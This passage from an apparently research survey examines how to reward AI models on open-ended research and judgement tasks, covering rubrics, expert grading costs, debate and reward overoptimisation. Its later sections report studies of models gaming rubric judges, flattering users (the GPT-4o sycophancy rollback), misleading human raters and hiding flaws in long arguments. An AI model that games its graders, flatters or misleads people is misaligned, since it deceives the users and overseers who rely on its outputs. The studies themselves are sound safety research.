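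*FutureWorld* (2026) avoids such leaks by using events that have not happened yet. It stores each prediction with the reasoning and searches that led to it, then assigns the reward once the outcome is known. *AlphaBet* (2026) uses one outcome to reward forecasts made on several dates, as information accumulates. This provides more training examples per event, but forecasts of the same event are not independent evidence of skill.

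Some research judgements can be stated as forecasts, such as the probability that a new training method will beat the old one by two points. This helps only if someone will run the experiment. Scoring forecasts also rewards the probability rather than the argument for it, so a model can earn a high reward with bad reasoning that happens to predict well.

### Measuring the choice of experiments

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures one part of research taste by its results. The tested model gets a machine-learning problem and decides which experiments to run. A second model, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code and reports back, so the tested model can't gain an advantage by programming well. The tested model has 40 hours on one GPU to get the best score it can on hidden test data. Twenty-four human experts worked on the eight problems under the same conditions, at least two per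 problem.

The main measure is a *compute multiplier*. If the best expert needs 40 GPU-hours to reach a certain score and a model needs 20, the model's multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 achieved 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37) at about a thirtieth of the experts' average cost. The best models' multipliers have doubled about every three months since December 2025. Their final scores, regardless of speed, have improved more slowly, doubling every 14.6 months.

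Models were still worse than experts at judging whether a result was meaningful. The strongest experts measured how much scores varied between identical runs, and then ignored improvements smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment.

Jaffe and Sherburn also looked for original ideas. A language model classified 540 of the models' final submissions and found no component that was new to the literature. About 1,600 further experiments from the most successful runs contained none either. But the human experts' submissions also contained none, so the result may reflect what works within 40 GPU-hours more than what models can invent.

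All eight TasteVal problems come with a quick and accurate score, which real research often lacks. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the score on four problems, Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With so few problems, the drop was not statistically significant, and the experts it was compared with could see their scores. TasteVal also leaves out the choice of problem, which Jaffe and Sherburn count as part of research taste.

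Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, come closer to that missing part, but they had to go back to human ratings. They asked models to choose between AI safety research proposals in 92 pairs on which experienced researchers had discussed their disagreements and held strong views. Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for another human. Because the test measures agreement with people, a model with better judgement than the researchers would lose marks for correctly disagreeing with them.

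## How far can a small amount of expert judgement be stretched?

An expert in the subject has to supply the reward when no experiment or later event can. A fairly small training run of 1,000 steps, with 64 prompts per step and eight samples per prompt, produces 512,000 outputs. DeepSeek's R1-Zero was trained on about ten times as many, but rules graded those. An expert who spent ten minutes on each of the 512,000 outputs would need about 85,000 hours, or 43 working years, to grade them all.

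Those hours cover only one opinion per output. If experts disagree as often as the computer scientists who compared AI-written proposals did, a reliable verdict could take fifteen opinions for each output, or 640 working years for the whole run.

Experts also have to grade the steps in order, because the grades from each step change the policy that produces the next step's outputs. A team of twenty experts would need more than four hours for each step and over two years for the run. A team of 512 could finish in about a month, but each expert would have to be on call to grade one output every ten minutes.

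### The price and supply of graders

Expert time is expensive but affordable. In October 2026, recruiters offered civil rights lawyers up to 400 dollars an hour to help train AI models, and condensed matter physicists 170, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), which draws on a Bloomberg report. The median advertised rate for mathematics and science roles open to US residents was 90 dollars an hour in early December, according to job-board data in AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card*. At that rate the 85,000 hours would cost about 7.7 million dollars, and at the physicists' rate about 14.5 million, before any fee for the company that recruits the graders.

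A large AI company could pay this for one run. But each grade applies only to the output that was graded, and the next model will write different outputs. A script that checks arithmetic can be reused on the next model at no extra cost.

The supply of experts is harder to judge. Mercor says about 30,000 professionals produce training data on its platform each week, according to 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026). Three hours from each would cover the whole run. However, that figure includes every profession Mercor recruits, and very few of those people could tell whether a proposal in, say, protein folding is new. "Expert" probably also covers very different levels of skill, since AITraining.jobs found that median pay for law, medicine and finance ranged from 24 dollars an hour on one platform to 300 on another.

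The work is also unstable. One writer in 凤凰网's article had been on a project for two days when it stopped without warning, and Mercor cancelled it soon afterwards. Wilkins reports in *Short Changed* that companies such as Mercor have ended thousands of contracts and restarted the work at much lower pay. This is bad for the graders, and it probably makes their grading worse, since people who keep leaving get little training or feedback.

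### Writing the criteria once

One way to save expert time is to have experts write down what a good answer needs and let a judge model do the grading. A *rubric* is a list of such criteria, usually with weights. The judge decides whether an answer meets each criterion j, which gives c_j = 1 or 0, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met:

$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

Suppose the prompt asks for a plan to test whether a bacterium causes stomach ulcers. The table shows an invented rubric for this prompt, with the weights that *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gave to four types of criterion.

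| Criterion | Type | Weight | Met? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives some patients an antibiotic and others a placebo | Essential | 1.0 | Yes |
| Tests whether the bacterium has gone after treatment | Essential | 1.0 | No |
| Fixes the number of patients in advance | Important | 0.7 | Yes |
| Follows patients for a year in case ulcers return | Optional | 0.3 | No |
| Avoids giving an acid-reducing drug to only one group | Pitfall | 0.9 | Yes |

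An ordinary answer key is a rubric with a single criterion. The plan meets criteria worth 2.6 out of 3.9, so its reward is 0.67. The judge only has to decide whether the plan contains a placebo group, which is much easier than deciding how good the plan is.

Rubrics save expert time only if the same prompts come up repeatedly. Grading eight samples at ten minutes each takes 80 minutes. In 凤凰网's article, writing a task's question, ideal answer and detailed criteria took several hours. If all 64,000 prompts in the run were different, writing rubrics by hand could take longer than grading the outputs. But if the run used 5,000 prompts about 13 times each, and each rubric took two hours, writing the rubrics would take 10,000 hours, compared with 85,000 for grading the outputs. Later models could also use them.

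Most researchers save more time by having a language model write the rubrics. Gunjal and colleagues had OpenAI models write rubrics for about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science questions, giving them a reference answer for each. They then trained Qwen2.5-7B with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. On HealthBench, which tests models on 5,000 medical conversations using criteria that doctors wrote, the best rubric-trained model scored up to 31% higher, in relative terms, than one trained on the judge's direct ratings from 1 to 10. On GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, the relative gain was up to 7%. The best version showed the judge the whole rubric and asked for one overall rating, rather than adding up the weights of the individual criteria.

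A further experiment on 1,000 of the HealthBench conversations helps to separate the causes:

| Source of the reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Judge's direct rating | 23.9% |
| Judge's rating, with a reference answer to compare | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubric, no reference answer | 32.0% |
| Model-written rubric, written from a reference answer | 35.9% |
| Human-written rubric | 34.8% |

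Showing the judge a good answer accounts for most of the gain, even without a rubric. Turning that answer into criteria adds about four points, and a model can do this as well as a person. This is encouraging for medicine, where good answers exist, but less so for questions nobody has answered. GPT-4o-mini was the judge in both training and testing, and HealthBench itself grades by rubric, so part of the gain may come from learning how that judge applies criteria. The gain on multiple-choice questions doesn't have this problem, but it is smaller.

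Model-written rubrics can also copy mistakes from the questions. One of the science questions asks how "immulcifiers", probably a garbled form of "emulsifiers", affect solubility. Its rubric gives a weight of 4, out of a maximum of 5, to explaining how immulcifiers work. An answer that pointed out that the word means nothing could lose those marks.

### Rubrics for research plans

Published papers already contain a great deal of expert judgement. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) used language models to turn each paper into a research goal, ten criteria for a good plan and a reference solution. The machine-learning part of their data contains 6,872 training goals. The policy, Qwen3-30B, writes a plan from the goal alone. A frozen copy of the same model grades the plan using the criteria and the reference solution, and access to these makes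 grading easier than planning.

For each criterion, the grader also checks the relevant part of the plan against seven general guidelines, such as "no overlooked flaws" and "cost and effort efficient". A criterion counts as met only if that part violates none of them. The reward is the share of criteria met, minus 1 if the plan exceeds 750 words or breaks the required format. In a test with a smaller policy, the full method met 29.7% of criteria, according to a stronger judge. This fell to 20.9% without the specific criteria and to 19.8% without the general guidelines.

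Goel and colleagues used their experts' time to test the trained policy. Twenty-five machine-learning experts compared plans from the trained and untrained policies for 100 goals. Three experts judged each goal, at 45 minutes per comparison, for a total of 225 hours. They preferred the trained policy's plan in 70% of comparisons. All three experts preferred the trained policy's plan for 31 goals and the untrained policy's plan for two. This is much stronger human evidence than the 60 choices used to test TIGER's taste-trained policies.

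The improvement was uneven. Experts thought the trained policy's plans were sounder and more likely to lead to good results, but preferred them only 43.7% of the time for clarity and 36.4% for feasibility. The average overall score rose from 7.31 to 7.89 out of 10. The policy had learned to add more of what the criteria required, including steps a sensible supervisor might have cut. Late in training, it began to satisfy its own grader without satisfying a stronger one. Nobody carried out the plans, so the study can't show whether the experts' preferences were right.

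In *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning*, Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues applied a similar idea to about 100,000 scientific and technical documents. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on rubrics from these documents also improved on four separate tests of mathematics and science. Documents can therefore supply a great many criteria, but only for questions that somebody has already worked on.

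### Changing the question to suit the rubric

Some questions are too broad for a useful rubric. No list can cover every good answer to "explain machine learning", so a rubric writer resorts to criteria such as "gives an accurate explanation", which leave the judge to decide what is accurate. *QUBRIC* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) therefore rewrites the question and the criteria together.

Four strong "teacher" models first answer the original question. Another model extracts the main points from their answers and writes a specific scenario in which one or two of those points are the correct conclusion. The grading criteria come from comparing a teacher's answer with the policy's and noting what the policy missed. Each criterion includes the knowledge needed to apply it. For example, one might require the answer to explain that water expands on freezing because of hydrogen bonding, which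 the judge can check without knowing chemistry. A filter then keeps questions that the policy passes 20% to 50% of the time, since GRPO learns most from mixed results.

Training on 8,000 such questions raised Qwen2.5-32B's score from 71.0 to 76.5 on the difficult prompts of ArenaHard, a test of general answer quality. Training with rubrics for the original questions lowered it to 68.6. The 8,000 questions also raised the model's average from 56.4 to 62.7 on three tests of legal, moral and narrative reasoning that were not part of the training. Its moral reasoning score rose from 50.7 to 56.6. These results come from single runs, and a model judge scored the legal and moral tests.

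The rise in moral reasoning is the most relevant result for philosophy, but the method removes what makes a conceptual question difficult. For example, "What do we owe to future people?" might become a case about a particular dam, with a required answer that weighs the cost of repairs against the risk to people downstream. A model could learn useful habits from thousands of such cases, but it would be rewarded for noticing that the original question rests on a confusion only if one of the teachers had already noticed it.

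A failed rubric criterion can also show where an answer went wrong, which a single score can't. Jin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Design the Feedback, Not Just the Reward*, trained a model to write web applications and traced each failure to the lines of code that probably caused it. In applications with below-average rewards, those lines were given three times the usual weight in training. Together with a more detailed reward, this raised the pass rate on one test by 14.4 percentage points to 41.25%. One could do something similar with an essay whose bad inference is in a single paragraph, if graders agreed on which paragraph it was.

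### What a rubric written in advance will miss

The writer of a rubric can require a placebo group, because nearly every good drug trial has one, but can't require a new idea that would make one plan better than all the others without having had that idea first. If the writer has already seen one good solution, the rubric may penalise a different one.

The example rubric in Goel and colleagues' paper shows how this happens. The goal is a system that improves the instructions given to language models before they use software tools. One criterion says that the system should use trial and error to simulate how people learn to use tools. The goal doesn't require this, and it looks like the original paper's approach. A plan with a better method would lose a tenth of its marks. Experts rated 84% of the criteria in the study as necessary for a good plan, so a good plan could do without about one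 in six.

*From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach to an extreme. Its reward depends on how many keywords from a reference answer appear in the policy's answer, the order they appear in, and simple style checks such as length. No judge model reads the answer during training. On five tests of open-ended requests, a 3-billion-parameter model trained this way averaged 31.1, compared with 28.3 when the reward came from a judge applying a rubric. Resemblance to a good answer evidently works as a reward for everyday requests. But with a reference answer from 1960, the correct proposal that bacteria cause ulcers would score close to zero.

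Experts could revise the rubric whenever the policy produces something unexpected, but they would first have to recognise that the answer was good, which takes the kind of judgement the rubric was meant to save. Goel and colleagues avoid this problem by leaving novelty and scientific value to the researcher who sets the goal, so their rubrics reward a competent plan for carrying out that researcher's idea.

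### Choosing which outputs people label

Experts can also save time by judging only the outputs where their judgement matters most. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on mathematics problems. The default reward was a majority vote among the policy's own samples, which often leads to collapse, but the method could request the correct answer for 20% of the problems.

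To choose the problems, Wang and colleagues measure how much the correct answer would change the advantages in GRPO. If A contains the advantages from the correct answer and Ã those from the majority vote, the value of a label is the distance between them:

$$s = \lVert A - \tilde{A} \rVert = \sqrt{\sum_i (A_i - \tilde{A}_i)^2}$$

Suppose four samples answer "What is 17 + 26?" The table shows what a label would be worth in four cases.

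| Samples | Advantages from the vote | Advantages from the correct answer | Value of a label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 43, 43, 33, 42 | +1, +1, −1, −1 | +1, +1, −1, −1 | 0 |
| 33, 33, 43, 42 | +1, +1, −1, −1 | −0.58, −0.58, +1.73, −0.58 | 3.55 |
| 33, 33, 42, 41 | +1, +1, −1, −1 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 2 |
| 33, 33, 33, 33 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 |

An expert label is most valuable here when the policy has sampled the right answer but a wrong answer got more votes. When no sample is right, a label can still keep the policy from learning a wrong answer, but the policy has no correct sample to learn from.

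Nobody can calculate this value before knowing the correct answer, so the method, called CARE, predicts it. One small classifier estimates whether the majority answer is right, using information such as the spread of answers, their lengths and the policy's internal activations. CARE keeps the majority answer for the problems where that answer looks most reliable. A second classifier estimates the value of labelling each remaining problem. People label the problems with the highest estimates, and CARE discards the rest. The table shows average accuracy on six sets of mathematics problems.

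| Labels used in training | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (majority vote) | 23.2% | 32.0% | 36.5% |
| 20%, chosen at random | 22.9% | 32.2% | 35.5% |
| 20%, chosen by CARE | 25.7% | 37.1% | 43.6% |
| All | 26.7% | 41.1% | 44.6% |

For the largest model, CARE achieved almost nine-tenths of the gain from labelling every problem. Labelling a random fifth of the problems produced no gain, because the policy still learned from wrong majority votes on the others. Random selection did better when the researchers trained only on the labelled problems. So part of CARE's success comes from excluding doubtful votes from training, which requires no expert time.

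The saving would be smaller for essays, because an expert has to grade each one separately, while one correct answer to a mathematics problem can be used to grade all eight samples. In the example run, labelling 20% of the 64,000 prompts takes 12,800 labels, or about 2,100 hours at ten minutes each. If the outputs were essays, grading 20% of them would take 102,400 grades, or about 17,000 hours. Essays also have no majority answer to fall back on, although a developer could ask for expert help where two judge models disagree.

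The last row of the arithmetic table matters most for new ideas. If every sampled answer attributes ulcers to stress, a label provides no training signal for GRPO, even if it comes from an expert who knows about the bacterium. The expert would have to write the missing answer, not just grade the ones the policy produced.

### Model-written critiques

Developers can use AI systems to help people grade, rather than letting the systems grade their successors outright. The simplest way is to have a model write a critique of each output. In a research paper, as in DeepSeek's proofs, confirming a flaw should often be easier than finding it. An expert who needs an hour to find a mistake in a statistical analysis might need two minutes to check it once a model has pointed to the line.

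Models are now good at finding such mistakes. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI systems. The best system caught 71, the worst caught 30, and all of them together caught 93. The seven that every system missed were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted information from the paper. This gap is worrying for philosophy, where ignoring the best objection is a common fault. Litvak also didn't count false alarms, and checking enough of them would use up any time the systems saved.

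Researchers who have received AI reviews report similar strengths and weaknesses. In a trial at the AAAI conference, reported in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026), survey respondents preferred AI reviews to human ones on six of nine measures of quality. But they also found AI reviews more likely to overemphasise minor issues, and 49.4% agreed that the AI review had overlooked points a human reviewer would probably have caught. One of the 45 scientists in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) thought AI reviews were very good on technical matters, while human reviewers made points that come only from years of experience.

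A critique helps the reward only if it improves the expert's grade. *EduPanel* (2026) planted errors in some of an AI judge's assessments of teaching videos and had experts check the assessments. The experts caught 44% of the planted errors and objected to 10% of the correct assessments. They changed their own ratings about as often when the AI judge was right (17%) as when it was wrong (21%).

Critiques can also make graders less independent, and a developer might mistake the resulting agreement for reliability. In *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), four people rated a paper after reading the same AI-written critique and gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6. The paper's original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. One paper and four people prove very little, but the narrower spread is what we would expect if the critique had anchored the ratings.

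### Debate between models

A single critic can be wrong or argue persuasively for a bad answer. In *debate*, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two equally capable models defend opposing answers and a judge decides which is right. Training rewards the winner, which gives each model an incentive to expose the other's mistakes, including those the judge would not have found alone. Irving and colleagues hoped that false claims would be harder to defend than to refute, which would make honest argument the best way to win.

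The largest recent test with people is *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, by Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026). It covers 507 judgements by non-experts about scientific and technological developments, such as supersonic aircraft and mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). About half the participants began with a false general belief about the topic. Participants chose between a true and a false specific statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and then chose again. Each copy had three turns of up to 100 words.

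| Method | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| One adviser, who may be arguing for the false statement | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate, individual judges | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, then a majority vote | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Debate, then a vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

All three improvements from debate were statistically significant, while having an adviser to question made no significant difference. But individual judges started well below the 50% expected from guessing. Some of their improvement may reflect that low starting point, and 57.6% is still a very noisy reward. Voting is more promising because non-experts are cheap and plentiful. Discussion among the judges after the debate added nothing, so a developer could just collect separate votes.

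When Carro and colleagues kept only the judgements of people who were at least 85% confident after a debate, accuracy rose from 61.3% to 75.0%, but only 27.6% of the judgements remained. It may be worth discarding the rest for training, much as CARE discards doubtful majority votes.

In an earlier experiment on claims about COVID-19, *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), human judges were right 70.1% of the time after debates, while AI judges that imitated people with particular backgrounds and beliefs were right 78.5% of the time. This suggests that models might replace the human judges as well, but Carro and colleagues found much less consistent results. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that was not quite statistically significant. The accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small model, fell from 72.3%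 to 47.5%.

The judge's disadvantage may also grow with time. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) proposes using debate to label rewards, but also cites a study of four games that test whether a weaker system can supervise a stronger one. Debate worked best of the four for a given difference in ability, but success fell in every game as the stronger system improved.

### When an argument hides its flaw

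Debate relies on the honest side being able to find the mistake and show it to the judge. A long argument can prevent this. Suppose a model defends a false conclusion with 100 steps, 99 of them sound. Its opponent may have good grounds for rejecting the conclusion but be unable to identify the faulty step. If the opponent challenges one step at random, the judge has a 99% chance of examining a sound step and siding with the wrong model. Researchers call such an argument an *obfuscated argument*. The dishonest model can make one without being able to locate the flaw itself, so questioning it may reveal nothing.

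A long argument can be wrong even if every step looks plausible. If each of 100 steps independently has a 99% chance of being right, the chance that all are right is only about 37%. The judge therefore can't accept an argument just because its steps look plausible, but can't reject every long argument either, because many true results in mathematics and science need one. In one proposed remedy, one model splits its claim into smaller ones and the other estimates how likely each is to be true. This lets the second model express doubt without having to locate the error.

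Carro and colleagues ran debates of at most 600 words on questions with factual answers, so the debates provide little evidence about long arguments. In philosophy, even a short argument can have a flaw that is hard to identify. Anselm's ontological argument, which is meant to prove that God exists from the definition of God, fits into a paragraph. Philosophers who reject it have disagreed for more than 900 years about which step is wrong.

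## What happens when a model is trained hard against an imperfect judge?

A judge that makes few mistakes on ordinary essays can still be a poor reward, because training produces many essays and reinforces the ones that score best. Suppose one essay in a thousand contains a fallacy that earns it the highest possible mark. The chance that at least one essay contains the fallacy is about 0.4% in a batch of four and 63% in a batch of 1,000. If the model keeps only the highest-scoring essay from a batch that contains the fallacy, it will probably keep a flawed one. Reinforcement learning makes the problem worse, because rewarding the fallacy makes it more common in the next batch.

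Training also amplifies small biases. Suppose raters pick the more flattering of two otherwise equal answers 55% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, this gives flattery a reward advantage of log(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2. With a drift penalty of β = 0.05, the sharpening formula multiplies the odds of a flattering answer by e⁴, or about 55. A policy that started out flattering people half the time would do so 98% of the time at the optimum.

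Researchers call this *overoptimisation*. The judge's score keeps rising after the quality it was meant to measure has started to fall.

### How far can training go before quality falls?

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human ratings would have cost too much, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of human raters. They trained smaller reward models on the gold model's labels, selected outputs that the smaller models scored highly, and checked how the gold model scored those outputs.

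The simplest way to select is *best-of-n*, which means sampling n outputs and keeping the one with the highest score. The KL divergence from the starting policy is then log n − (n − 1)/n. If d is the square root of that divergence, the true reward (here, the gold model's score) follows

$$R = d(\alpha - \beta d)$$

The number α sets how fast the true reward rises at first, and β sets how fast the judge's errors reduce that gain. (This β is unrelated to the drift penalty.) With α = 1 and β = 0.1, the true reward peaks at d = 5 and returns to its starting level at d = 10. The table compares this judge with a worse one.

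| d | Samples needed | True reward, β = 0.1 | True reward, β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 150 | 1.60 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 22,000 | 2.10 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 24 million | 2.40 | 0 |
| 5 | 200 billion | 2.50 | −1.25 |

With the better judge, best-of-n reaches peak quality at about 200 billion samples, far more than anyone will draw. With the worse judge, quality starts to fall after about 150 samples. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data up to n = 1,000 and then tested it successfully up to n = 60,000, where d is about 3.2.

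For reinforcement learning, the best fit was d(α − β log d). It moves the policy much further from its starting point for the same gain, so equal values of d do not mean equal amounts of optimisation in the two methods.

The fall in true quality requires either that large errors are more common than a bell curve allows, or that the judge gets worse as the outputs become less like its training data. Random noise in the scores can't explain the fall alone. If quality and error were independent and followed equally wide bell curves, half of any rise in the score would be real, and true quality would keep improving.

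*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same rise and fall in methods that train the policy on people's comparisons without a separate reward model. Correcting for length did not prevent the fall and may have made it worse. One possible reason is that a model that can no longer raise its score through length can still do so in other ways. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes wordiness, flattery and invented reasoning as complementary ways to raise a score.

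Gao and colleagues could not give a clean rule for how much extra ratings help. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. With M comparisons and a limit of K on the KL divergence, the achievable gain is roughly proportional to

$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\ K)}$$

The comparisons can help a developer identify the best of the outputs they cover, but the best of m random draws from a bell curve improves very slowly as m grows, roughly with the square root of the logarithm of m. If the gain were exactly proportional to that square root, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would raise it by about 40%. Ten times as many comparisons would justify increasing K by only about 2.3.

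The rule fitted their experiments well, but these used a 70-billion-parameter model in place of people. They have not yet tested it with human ratings or by training a policy. The rule also assumes that someone chooses in advance which pairs to compare, so it doesn't apply to ratings of the policy's latest outputs collected during training.

### Fooling the reward model or fooling people

An output can exploit a quirk of the reward model that people don't share. For example, Stiennon and colleagues' reward model undervalued edits that made summaries shorter. Anyone who reads the policy's latest outputs can give such failures low ratings, and retraining the reward model on those ratings should correct the quirk.

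An output can also fool the people who rate it. When it does, more ratings from the same people under the same conditions repeat the mistake, and a reward model that predicts those ratings more accurately reproduces it more closely.

The best-known experiment on models fooling people, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), used two tasks with known answers. In one, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice, and thirty-five people had three minutes to judge each answer. In the other, the model wrote programs, and ten students, who could run and test them, had ten minutes to judge each one.

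The story task used two reward models, one trained on judgements of similar arguments and one on general chatbot preferences. A program received a reward of 1 if it passed the two simplest tests, because students in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own. The table shows how often people approved wrong outputs.

| Task and reward | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
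| Stories, task-specific reward model | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Stories, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Overall approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, while correctness barely changed. The trained story models invented more convincing evidence and contradicted themselves less. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read, and its wrong programs could pass every test the students wrote. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness directly, the models misled people far less often.

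In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later reported serious faults in this experiment. The stories averaged about 5,000 tokens, but the training code cut them to 482, and in roughly 87% of cases the remaining text didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The reward model received none of the story. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original code, the trained models answered with the same letter about 98% of the time.

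They then repeated the training for the general reward model with full stories, a newer language model and a reasoning step. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the reward rose with it. When they cut the stories again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance.

In a reply included in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, Wen and colleagues defend the setup as realistic. They point out that many companies lack the computing power to train on long texts, and that people in a hurry can't check a long article either.

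The criticism seems right about ordinary chatbot training, where developers would try to give the reward model the relevant text. But the faulty version is closer than the corrected one to how new ideas are graded. A reviewer who reads a proposal before anyone has run the experiment also lacks the evidence that would settle the matter, and can only reward what sounds right. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study, so we don't know whether the corrected policies mislead people. They also did not retrain the programming model, although they found that the code had cut off about a third of the programming prompts too.

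Related studies give some support to this worry. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), RLHF raised the share of answers with a top rating to more than 80%, but answers also contained more empty rhetoric, unverified claims and true statements chosen to mislead. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) used simulated users to study how training on approval creates an incentive to manipulate the people most open to it. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) looked at conversations in which a person or a model tried to steer someone towards a wrong answer. Flattery predicted success even after allowing for the other tactics used. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that a policy rewarded for people's approval might learn to flatter them.

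### The flattering update to GPT-4o

*Sycophancy* means telling people what they want to hear. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) sets out conditions under which a bias in people's preferences passes into the reward and then into the trained model's behaviour. In April 2025, OpenAI had to withdraw a model because of sycophancy. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

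OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

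The usual tests had looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and went ahead because of the positive ratings. It later called this "the wrong call". It finished releasing the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it on 28 April.

This was at least partly a case of fooling people, since the ratings accurately recorded what users liked at the time. More ratings of the same kind would probably have made the flattery worse. But OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment, and it released several changes together, so we can't tell from this case how much the thumbs-up reward contributed. People noticed the error within days because the model had a huge number of users and the behaviour was easy to recognise. A subtly bad argument about consciousness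 would have far fewer readers, and they might not agree that it was bad.

### Rubrics and judge models

A policy can exploit rubrics as well. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and science questions with either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. They checked the results with a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6.

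At regular intervals, the researchers looked at criteria that the training judge had just begun to count as met. With the weak judge, the share that all three panel models rejected rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the stronger judge, it stayed between 15% and 28%. Both judges mistakenly gave credit when an answer met only part of a criterion, merely implied the required point, or mentioned a related topic.

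The other problem, the rubric itself, remained even with a better judge. After medical training with the stronger judge, a panel of models using the rubric preferred the trained policy's answers on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubric, the panel preferred the *untrained* model's answers on 78.4%. The table shows how the ratings changed on a seven-point scale.

| Quality | Change after training |
|---|---|
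| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |
| Overall quality | −1.02 |

About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for including something, and less than 9% for being accurate or leaving something out. The policy therefore learned to write long answers with more claims, including more false ones. Listing points that an essay on free will should mention is much easier than listing every way it could be confused.

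Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted known biases in a judge to see whether a model would learn to exploit them during training. The judge added a bonus for certain words, a certain format, phrases of blessing, or the model's praise of its own answer. The researchers tested each bias on two sets of tasks.

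The policy exploited the bias in six of the eight runs, starting between step 68 and step 478. It tended to do so sooner if the favoured feature was already more common in good answers, because training then reinforced the feature along with answer quality. When the judge favoured self-praise, the policy's score on a medical test fell from 42.8 before training to 36.1, whereas training without the bias raised it to 47.4. The other two runs show that training doesn't exploit every error, at least within a limited number of steps. But a developer who doesn't know a judge's biases can't count on them going unexploited.

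*The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) describes experiments in which rewriting a paper raised AI reviewers' scores although the science stayed the same. If those scores are used as a reward, either better ideas or better prose can raise it, and a policy in training will improve whichever is easier.

### Which countermeasures help?

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, true reward depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point, so penalizing that movement had about the same effect as stopping early. They warn that this may depend on the training settings. The penalty is also just as large for a good new idea as for nonsense that fools the judge, if the starting policy was equally unlikely to write either.

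Stopping early works well if the developer knows when to stop. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) graded a model throughout training with both the judge used to train it and a stronger judge. On medical questions, the model's score from the training judge rose to 72%, while its score from the stronger judge peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined. On science questions, its score from the stronger judge fell from 67.5% to about 46%.

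Their countermeasure drops a random 30% to 50% of each rubric's criteria at every step, so that the policy can't rely on satisfying any one of them. On science questions, this raised the stronger judge's average score late in training by up to 7 points. But scores in those runs still fell from their peaks to about 53%, so stopping the ordinary run when it scored 67.5% would have worked much better. A stronger judge costs too much to run on every output, but occasional checks with one can show when to stop. *RubricArmor* (2026) instead repairs faults in the rubric before training starts.

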